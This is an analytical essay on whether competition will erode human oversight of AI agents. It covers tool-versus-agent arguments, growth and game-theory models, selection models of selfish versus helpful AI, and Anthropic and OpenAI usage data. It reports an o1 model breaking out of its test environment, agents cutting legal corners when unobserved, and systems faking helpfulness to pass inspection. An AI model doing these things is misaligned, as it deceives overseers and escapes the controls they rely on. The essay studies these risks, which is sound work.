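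Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of arguing that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. In 2021 it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though both tasks might have seemed to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with a very limited understanding of their surroundings. Translation and protein classification did not seem to need planning, and specialised systems might need less of it than general ones. He left about a 20% chance that there would not be strong incentives to build systems that plan.

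### People with tools against agents

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, is much more certain. He claims that once human-level AI agents are possible, they will be able to beat teams of people and AI tools in every important contest, including those for money, power and knowledge. *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) describes agency as a feedback loop in which an agent uses its knowledge and resources to acquire more of both, and to plan better, until it has enough to achieve its goal directly. He argues that people could not stay ahead by using better AI tools, because "AGI agents can use the AI tools too". If both sides have the same tools, the outcome depends on who directs them, and he expects AI to do that faster and better.

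He compares a person working with an AI to someone riding in a vehicle. A dirt bike depends on its rider, who steers partly by shifting weight. In more powerful vehicles, passengers are dead weight and matter only at the beginning and end of the trip. Similarly, people might choose an agent's goal and benefit from the result, but would only slow the agent down in between.

If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every part of the job, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. A person would then contribute only what nobody can do for them, such as saying what they want or taking legal responsibility. Below that level, the conclusion can easily be false. An agent that is better at nine parts of a job may still do worse than a team in which a person does the tenth. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people did improve results when they were the stronger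 partner.

Kokotajlo calls his theory "a beta version at best" and says he has offered analogies and intuitions but nothing like a proof or a decisive study. His forecast about human-level agents is also still untested, because its condition seems not to have been met by the middle of 2026. In a podcast episode recorded that July, the host Rob Wiblin described complex real-world work as a remaining gap (Wiblin, 2026). Researchers were trying to measure it with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop, where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

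Stuart Armstrong makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on agents outcompeting tools. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI system itself, which may be the most capable of them. For many goals, the best plan will then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A shopkeeper who asks how to keep a website running might get the sensible advice to give the system access to the server and let it repair faults as they occur. Armstrong notes that a complicated plan might also turn the tool into an agent less explicitly, as a side effect, or might lead people to consult the tool constantly and do as it recommends.

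One commenter objected that a tool with a finite instruction, such as "do this and stop", would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. Another participant replied that a tool can suggest a plan that would make it an agent, and then stop. Both seem right. The tool's design protects the owner to the extent that a person can turn the plan down. But the owner asked for the best plan, and a rival may accept the one the owner rejected. Armstrong's title uses the word "want" loosely, since the argument holds even if the tool has no preference about what it becomes.

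### General ability without a general agent

Drexler disputes the premise that people need a general agent. Section 12 of his 2019 report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argues that customers want services such as a design for a spacecraft, care for a patient or a proof of a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. The general ability an economy needs is creating new services when demand arises, and Drexler treats that as one more service. AI systems could specify a new product, design it, test it, release it and improve it from users' feedback. None of them would have to modify itself or have every ability.

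Drexler's services include agents, as long as their tasks have limits, so he is not defending tool AI in Karnofsky's sense and would not deny that a system sometimes has to act on its own. He opposes replacing many limited systems with one that has open-ended goals, which he thinks would make AI considerably less safe without making it more capable. With separate services, developers can test each component, commission competing versions and set one system to look for faults in another's proposals. Drexler also thinks strong optimisation can make a component safer, because training it hard on a limited task penalises wasted effort, so it would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

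He concedes that the services that build useful AI products could also build a general agent, and he expects that somebody will do it unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He argues only that competition does not *require* general agents.

Carlsmith replies with an imaginary chief executive made of separate AI systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third estimates whether a panel of people would judge each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. No single system aims to run the company profitably within the law, but the whole does because someone designed it to. Carlsmith also notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents. Carlsmith's concern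 requires only a system that plans with an understanding of power, and a collection of services could be such a system.

Drexler's design leaves room for human oversight. A panel of people could take over the legal and ethical review, and inspectors could read what passes from one system to the next, which is much harder inside a single neural network. But Carlsmith expects efficiency to push these people out as the other parts get faster, because the slow parts increasingly limit the speed of the whole, as Amdahl's law describes. He adds that a person whose part does not constrain what the whole system does might as well not be there. The design itself gives a competitive firm little reason to keep people in these roles.

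The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises a different objection, about where an AI system's intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) points out that he is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but stronger than her when he drives a forklift. Strength can belong to the combination of a driver and a machine, and he thinks intelligence can too. A *generative pretrained transformer* (GPT), the type of model behind ChatGPT, learns to continue a sequence of text. It can keep getting better at that without having any goals, and a person or an AI agent can then use its ability for their own.

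When a reader pointed him to Branwen's essay, Barak answered that he did not dispute that agents are useful or insist that people must always stay in the loop. He saw the relationship between tools and agents as "specialization" rather than competition. Training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, too many to make if the system has to act and wait for a result each time. Predicting a fixed collection of text avoids that delay. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and described the rest as a light adapter that turned the model into a chatbot.

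This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system must act in order to become intelligent, but a weaker one to the claim that agents will win. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a good predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent", and that competition encourages people to do so. He gave the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next step and carries it out. Barak had already made a similar point about building agents from GPTs. He thought the political landscape would change if most of an agent's intelligence came from a model that many others could also use. A world of many competing agents would then be more likely than one dominated by a single system, though he did not claim that it would be safer.

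### What developers built

Developers of today's agents have mostly combined the two methods. They pretrain a model to predict text, train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and connect it to software that carries out its choices. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) offers some support to both camps. It calls agency "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because every action tests an expectation against the world. Its main example is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games and, according to its developers, played better as they removed human input. But the paper also notes that current agents are built on models pretrained by generic methods on large amounts of data, and that people still set most of the goals.

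Barak's account fits pretraining best, because static text gave these models most of their general knowledge before they had acted on anything. His figure of 99.9% is probably out of date, though, because companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The share of computation is also a poor measure of what each stage contributes. Imitating human players took AlphaGo only to professional level, and the rest of its strength came from play.

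Branwen's argument would lead us to expect this further training. The essay never proposed starting from nothing, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But the practice environments are mostly artificial, so the method's success shows that models learn from acting in some environment, not that a company has to let the finished model act unsupervised in its accounts department. A firm could train a model on thousands of simulated spreadsheets and then use it only for suggestions. If the firm lets the model act instead, the reason is more likely to be that waiting for people takes time than that a model limited to suggestions would be less intelligent.

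Parts of Drexler's forecast have held up better than others. In the Import AI issue *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with seeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as one inscrutable, independent agent. The practice environments for browsers and spreadsheets fit his emphasis on particular tasks. So does the argument in Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the industry has narrowed its search for general intelligence to coding and AI research. Claude Code's auto mode, in which one model acts and another reviews, also looks like a small version of his arrangement.

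But Drexler imagined separate specialised systems, whereas companies sell the same general model as a translator, a programmer and an office assistant. He acknowledged in 2023 that language models had weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, though not decisively. He also thought that such agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. The narrowing that Reed describes does not necessarily keep AI systems limited either, because Reed is discussing the hope that AI which is good at AI research will go on to produce everything else.

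Carlsmith's argument from usefulness has held up well as a prediction of what developers would try to make. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were exploring or developing agents, although a developer can explore agents without committing to build one. Available techniques mattered too, since a model trained on internet text inevitably learns a good deal about companies, governments and computer security, whether or not its job requires it. Carlsmith had warned that this kind of training was badly suited to limiting what a system knows about its situation. His suggestion that developers might train planners first and specialise them later was less accurate, because developers trained models on prediction first, and most of the planning ability that customers pay for came from later training.

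The evidence on by-products is weaker. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Nobody had asked o1 to take that initiative, but its developers had already trained it to solve problems, so the case doesn't show pure text prediction turning into planning. It also leaves open whether such initiative extends to seeking power.

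People turned tools into agents themselves, with programs like the one Tallinn had described to Karnofsky, because the result was useful. Armstrong's route, in which a tool produces a cunning plan to persuade people to make it an agent, has hardly been necessary.

The biggest thing Branwen described that developers have yet to build is a system that keeps learning from its own work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this is the main thing missing. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two argue that the world is too complex for any model to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep updating itself from experience. They have an interest in the claim because they founded a company to build such agents,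 but their success would change the comparison with tools. A model that learned on the job would improve with every action it took, and a firm that held each action for approval would collect that experience more slowly than rivals that didn't. Its system would then become less capable than theirs, as Branwen predicted, as well as taking longer over each task.

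## When does competition force cautious actors to give up oversight?

A firm that makes its agents wait for approval gets slower work and, if agents come to learn on the job, less capable agents. It may still think the added safety is worth it. Competition forces the firm to give up this oversight only if autonomy brings a large gain and rivals make that gain at the firm's expense.

### How much autonomy might be worth

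At the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated the gain for a whole economy by comparing two imaginary futures that both start in 2025. In "Tool World", AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can also do whole jobs alone, and firms can add more of them by buying computers. Output in the two worlds is

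Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. If there is one agent for every two workers and each agent does the work of two people, effective labour doubles and output rises by 57% with the same machines and technology. Agents also do research, which raises *A* over time. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, but the number of researchers depends on the number of people.

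Most of the AI-related quantities are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 1,000 simulations. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times larger on average, but a few simulations with runaway growth raise that figure. After twenty years, an economy growing at the median Agent World rate of 4.6% would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at Tool World's 2.0%. In roughly 2% of simulations, Tool World came out slightly ahead because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

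Sytsma calls the general result unsurprising, because human population growth limits Tool World by definition and agents remove that limit. Sytsma assumes that each agent is at least as productive as an average worker and can replace one perfectly. Agents are also assumed to cause no disasters, none are misaligned, and replacing workers causes no upheaval. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper bound on the economic gain from agents than to a forecast. It also doesn't measure the cost of human oversight, because an agent whose work people audit every evening fits neither of the two worlds being compared.

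In the simulations, agents added little to growth where they made up less than a quarter of all researchers, and the most where they made up over 90%. If that is right, a country that used agents sparingly would miss most of the benefit. But Sytsma also calculated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on the planner's attitude to risk, to make up for the lost growth until 2045. Sytsma describes this as a fairly low bar if the danger is human extinction or permanent loss of control.

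This doesn't show that rivals would have to follow, because Sytsma modelled a single economy with no competitors. A country that kept to tools would still grow at about 2% a year, and its people would be richer in 2045 than they are now. Its neighbours' faster growth would put pressure on it only if it were made worse off as a result, for example by losing export markets or becoming less secure.

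### A game between two firms

Two firms sell the same service and use agents to provide it. Each can pay people to review the agents' work or let the agents run without review. The table shows their monthly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by dropping review, whatever B does. If B keeps review, A earns 4 instead of 3, and if B drops it, A earns 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both firms drop review and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

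The payoff of 4 for dropping review alone tempts a firm to move first, and a prize like the one in Sytsma's model would make that payoff larger. A cautious firm is forced to follow because it would earn only 1 if it kept review after its rival dropped it. Suppose instead that B's customers are loyal, so that B would still earn 2.5 if only A dropped review. A would still be tempted, but B would now do better to keep its reviewers than to copy A and earn 2, so only A would drop review. Some firms can therefore keep oversight even when the gain from autonomy is large, as long as they do not lose too much business to the others.

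Repeated competition can also help firms keep review. If each firm drops review for good as soon as the other does, the firm that drops it first earns 4 for one month and 2 in every month after that, instead of a steady 3. Keeping review is the better plan if a dollar next month is worth at least 50 cents today. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other's reviewers are really checking anything, and customers and competitors usually cannot.

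Now suppose that any firm that drops review has to pay 1.5.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A drops review** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B keeps review, A now earns 3 by keeping it too and 2.5 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 0.5 by dropping it. Keeping review is the better choice either way, so neither firm needs to trust the other. Any charge above 1 has this effect in this game. The charge could be a fine, compensation to victims, an insurance premium or lost customers.

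### Losses that fall on outsiders

A charge like this is easiest to justify when carelessness hurts people outside the firm, a harm economists call an *externality*. Suppose that each firm without review causes outsiders an average of $1.5 million a month in harm, for example through identity theft from its records. If both firms drop review, they make a combined profit of $4 million but cause $3 million in harm. That leaves society with $1 million, compared with $6 million if both keep review. Under the break-even rule for review, each firm would keep its reviewers only if it had to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm it causes.

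Rare disasters make this harder. A 1% monthly chance of causing $150 million in damage also averages $1.5 million a month. But a firm with only $50 million would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid, so its average cost is only $0.5 million a month, even if courts always find it liable.

Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for the full risk of their agents every month, provided the insurer had enough money to pay the full claim. Catalini (2026) expects this kind of business to grow. As agents become able to do more than people can afford to verify, value should move toward trustworthy checking and companies that can insure the outcomes of agents' work. An insurer would still need to know how often agents fail and which clients actually review their work. It would have little basis for pricing an accident that has never happened.

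### Selection without anyone deciding

The two firms reason about their profits, but competition can have the same effect through selection, without anyone reasoning. Selection requires that firms or AI systems differ from each other, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some characteristics help them spread. Suppose that firms with review and firms without it start with equal shares of an industry. If those with review grow by 5% a quarter and those without it by 10%, the firms without review will have 72% of the industry after five years and 87% after ten, even though no manager has changed policy.

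Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the same process will shape AI systems themselves. Developers build new models on their most successful ones, and competitors imitate those. Hendrycks expects the winners to be autonomous and selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system could be selfish in this sense without bad intentions, for example by being so useful that nobody is willing to switch it off.

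In a story Hendrycks uses to illustrate the argument, companies begin by checking their agents' work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they remove the checks to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as running a marketing campaign based on past successes, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some companies also use weaker rules than others. An agent told not to get *caught* breaking the law usually behaves like one told never to break it, but it can occasionally profit from an option the other must refuse. Even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, Hendrycks expects less scrupulous rivals to outcompete them.

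An agent with more options can do at least as well as one with fewer, which is also the logic of Branwen's "trivial proof". But an agent's success here depends on whether people choose to copy it, and they can select for other traits, as dog breeders have done by breeding gentle animals from gentle parents. Most customers do not want an agent that deceives them or gets them prosecuted. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that they may not find out, because a company may see that its agent met an ambitious target but have no idea how.

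Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on poor detection. If cutting a corner earns $1,000 and getting caught costs $20,000, the unscrupulous agent comes out ahead only when the chance of detection is below 5%. Selection would favour the law-abiding agent if the chance were higher. The pressure is real, but whether it leads to selfish systems depends on how well people can inspect what they buy and on what happens to those who buy badly.

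### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from the same three conditions and find that selection can favour helpful AI, at least for a while. They model families of AI systems whose copies share an underlying model and infrastructure. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned, but they mean only what the system does, not what it aims at.

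Helping people puts a family of copies at a disadvantage in an ordinary round. But each round also has a probability *p* that a shared failure, such as a fault in the common model, hits every copy at once. The copies then need someone to restore them, and if people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, helping works as insurance. A family that never helped would grow fastest until the first failure and might then disappear.

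Lo and Zhao calculate the share of helpful behaviour that gives a family the fastest growth in the long run. If people offer no other reward, it is

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r

In this formula, *s* is the accuracy with which people direct their help toward helpful copies, and *r* equals 2*s* − 1, which is zero when people choose at random. The ratio *a/h* compares how well the AI systems can restore themselves with how well people can restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helpfulness. The table shows example results for a 2% chance of failure per round and a service that uses 10% of a copy's resources.

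| People's accuracy | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Even perfect judgement by people produces helpful behaviour only a fifth of the time, because failures are rare and help takes a lot to provide. Judgement that is 85% accurate produces none, because too much of the help goes to copies that did not earn it. Once the AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, no level of accuracy is enough.

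Regular rewards are much more effective. If people judge perfectly which copies are helpful and give them a bonus of at least 10% of their normal output, the bonus makes up for what a copy gives up by helping, and selection favours helping all the time. If people judge correctly only 75% of the time, the bonus has to be 20%. Like the charge in the two-firm game, the reward works by making the desired behaviour more profitable.

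Lo and Zhao show how these conditions can weaken. AI systems may invest in their own ability to recover. They may also become so numerous that people's limited capacity to help is spread too thinly, which has the same effect without any technical progress. In the example with perfect judgement, doubling the number of copies halves the help available for each, so *a/h* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the helpful share falls from 10% to almost nothing. Judging AI systems also takes work, but everyone benefits when the systems behave well, including people who did none of the judging. If the benefit is entirely shared, selection in the model eliminates the people who make the effort. Firms that pay for review while their competitors save the money face much the same problem.

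A larger penalty can backfire when the regulator makes mistakes. This can't happen in the game, where everyone can see who dropped review, so a larger charge on careless firms always works at least as well. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator who misjudges 10% of systems and restricts the copying of those that seem selfish. Real helpfulness takes 10% of a system's resources, faking it takes 15%, and escaping the regulator's control takes 20%. With these numbers, helpful systems do best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. A weaker penalty leaves selfish systems with the advantage, while a stronger one hurts helpful systems so much through mistaken penalties that the fakers, who always pass inspection, overtake them.

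Good behaviour may also fade when controls end. If people then reward AI systems whether or not they help, and helping shrinks the fully helpful type by 5% per round relative to the selfish type, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over a human generation of 50 rounds.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the quantities the thresholds depend on. Their model also leaves out the companies that currently decide which AI systems get copied. Still, it improves on Hendrycks's argument by recognizing that the direction of selection can change. It also makes oversight part of the competition, because people who stop checking what their AI systems do cannot direct rewards to the ones that behave well.

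### The case that control pays

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that competition will remove the human in the loop. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that requiring a person to approve every action gives up most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. But Narayanan and Kapoor call this an extreme form of oversight. Firms can also audit agents periodically, monitor them for unusual behaviour, restrict their access, make their actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. They expect firms to want these controls because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

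Part of their evidence is the gap between what AI systems can do and what they can do reliably. A program can learn chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their tests gradually. A tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

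Caution of this kind slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, but wherever adoption is slow, regulators and insurers have time to act, and firms have time to learn which controls they need.

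Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms have raced each other to cut safety in industries such as garment manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They argue that in each case firms could leave others to bear the cost, and the race ended once regulation made the firms bear it themselves. Self-driving cars are their main example of a market that rewards safety. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence to operate, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's outcome is still unclear. Four companies are a small sample, but a causal link between safety and commercial success is plausible because crashes are easy to see and to blame on someone.

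This argument is a strong reply to the claim that competition always punishes caution, but a weaker reason to expect oversight to last. If firms keep controls because agents are unreliable, they have less reason to keep them as agents improve. Slow adoption also delays the competitive pressure without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on organisations to test AI systems on less important work before trusting them with more important work. Hendrycks describes the same trial period, but in his story a long record of good work persuades people to stop checking. That record could be excellent evidence about routine mistakes and still be very weak evidence about what an agent would do with far more access than it has ever had.

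### What long tasks cost

Agents' running costs give firms another reason to keep checking them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour, the cost of a software engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's earlier o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, and it failed half of them.

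Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates and several times too high. The wider trend is also disputed, because successive models working at the limit of their abilities do not seem to have become more expensive relative to people. The same performance has also become much cheaper since then. These figures are therefore a poor guide to agent costs in late 2026, but they do show that the longest task an agent can complete may not be economical.

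Failed attempts make long tasks more expensive still. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines running costs with Ord's earlier suggestion that an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. In that case,

average number of attempts = 2^(task length / length at which half of attempts succeed)

If an agent completes half of all five-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, it would need on average two attempts at a five-hour task, four at a ten-hour task and 256 at a 40-hour task. A person's cost rises only in proportion to the task's length, so a person is cheaper above some length, and Stakenborg argues that lower prices per step hardly change that length. Assuming a constant failure rate may be too pessimistic. If agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, the 40-hour task might take about 20 attempts, which is still many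 more than the five-hour task needs.

Checking results along the way can greatly reduce the work an agent has to do. Suppose someone divides the 40-hour task into eight five-hour parts, checks each result and has the agent redo only the parts that failed. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task needs about 80 hours of agent work. With a check only at the end, it would need 256 attempts at the full task, or 10,240 hours. Even a firm that cared nothing for safety would therefore spend far more if it removed the earlier checks to save money.

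Once an agent can complete half of all 40-hour tasks, however, the same checks reduce the work from 80 hours to about 44. Saving 36 hours of cheap computing may not be worth eight interruptions. Agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this reason for oversight is weakening fastest in the work they do best. Where an automatic test can tell whether each part works, the firm can check the work without a person. Cost therefore gives firms a reason to keep human oversight mainly in long tasks whose results only a person can judge.

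### Where the pressure is strongest

The pressure from competition depends on how quickly a rival's advantage hurts other firms and how much a firm has to pay for being careless. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Sector | How soon a rival's advantage hurts | What carelessness costs the firm | Pressure to drop human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Fractions of a second | Its own trading losses, immediately | Overwhelming for single trades, weak for checks before the market opens |
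| Software | Weeks or months | Repairs and lost customers, though others may bear much of the harm | Strong for routine changes |
| Self-driving cars | Years | Lawsuits or the loss of its licence | Weak |
| Social media feeds | Months | Little, since harm is hard to trace | Strong |
| Weapons | Seconds in battle, years in planning | Few outside penalties | Strong |
| Development of advanced AI | Months | Far less than the worst possible damage | Strong |

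Some safeguards can survive fast competition, as financial trading shows. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets added new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. A firm that paused alone would lose money to its competitors, but a halt applies to every firm at once, so none falls behind. A halt is often easier to arrange than a charge on careless firms, because the authority does not need to find out who was careless.

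Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on automated recommendations. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these recommendations do. Without an identifiable victim or cause, neither customers nor courts can penalize a firm. Office agents could resemble either case. An agent that wires money to the wrong account leaves a clear trail, but one that makes a thousand slightly unfair hiring decisions may not.

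Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, though their argument would be hardest to make there. They observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the harm from a badly run power station falls mostly on the country that built it. A state that gives up a military advantage, however, may lose a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* imagines leaders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they automate them, and a 99% chance of defeat if they don't. They might well accept the 10%. If two rival states each take an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%. No court or regulator has the authority to penalize both states for the risk they impose on everyone else.

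Developers of the most advanced AI are subject to national law, but their position is otherwise similar. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI than about careless use of it, since they think most harm comes from use. But a lead of a few months may be worth a great deal. In Sytsma's model, enabling agents to start copying themselves a year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's economic output. A catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for, and most of its victims would be outsiders. Fines and lawsuits therefore cannot fully correct the incentive to rush, which is one reason some AI companies' leaders and staff want governments to set the pace for every developer.

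## Is human oversight of AI agents shrinking in practice?

Usage records can show whether human oversight of agents is shrinking, but they rarely show why. People may check less to keep up with competitors, because approving an agent's actions all day is tedious, or because the agent has earned their trust through good work. Only the first reason directly supports the claim that cautious actors have to follow careless ones, since people who stop checking out of boredom or confidence would do so even without competitors.

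Each of these reasons should produce a different pattern. If firms are cutting oversight because of rivalry, it should fall fastest where falling behind a competitor soon hurts them, and they should be willing to keep more of it if their competitors did too. If people are mostly avoiding tedium, hobbyists should drop oversight as readily as companies. If the reason is earned trust, that trust should follow a good record and collapse after a serious failure.

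### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for manual approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the assistant starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

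Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the assistant run has to step in when it goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying attention, but their most common reasons for interrupting relate more to getting the work done than to preventing harm.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
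|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
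| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections probably prevented serious mistakes, though an interruption comes too late for an action that does its damage at once.

The assistant stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on harder tasks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions restore some of the oversight that users had given up, but the assistant decides when to involve a person, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

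Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small amount of unusually ambitious use. An influx of beginners might also have hidden a change among existing users.

After mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users had doubled and because people back from their holidays had switched from hobby projects to more limited work tasks. If the second explanation is right, people gave the assistant its longest unsupervised runs on hobby projects, where they had no competitors to worry about, which would point to convenience or perhaps curiosity as the motive.

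Other figures look more like earned trust. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But staff at an AI company also work under heavy competitive pressure, and these averages can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of trust. The longest runs grew gradually rather than jumping with each new model, but that doesn't separate them either, because people can come to trust a good assistant gradually and can also gradually stop paying attention. In Anthropic's later experiment, the testers who let most of the dangerous commands through were still approving requests by hand.

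Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted to give agents more autonomy from the start. Any later fall in manual approval would also partly reflect the company's decision to make auto mode the default, rather than a change in users' preferences.

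Anthropic could see only individual actions from agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of 998,481 actions, about 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 actions, looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which would happen even without competition.

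Claude made these classifications. Researchers who checked them by hand found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. However, a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Classifying single actions also misses harm that builds up over many steps. An agent that copies a file, changes a permission and sends a message might be doing routine work or stealing data.

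### More agents for each person

Oversight can also shrink when each person runs more agents, even if nobody changes an approval setting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, found that until June, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and at the busiest point of a typical day, more than two in three researchers had four or more agents working at once. At 5.7 to one, a researcher who only watched agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

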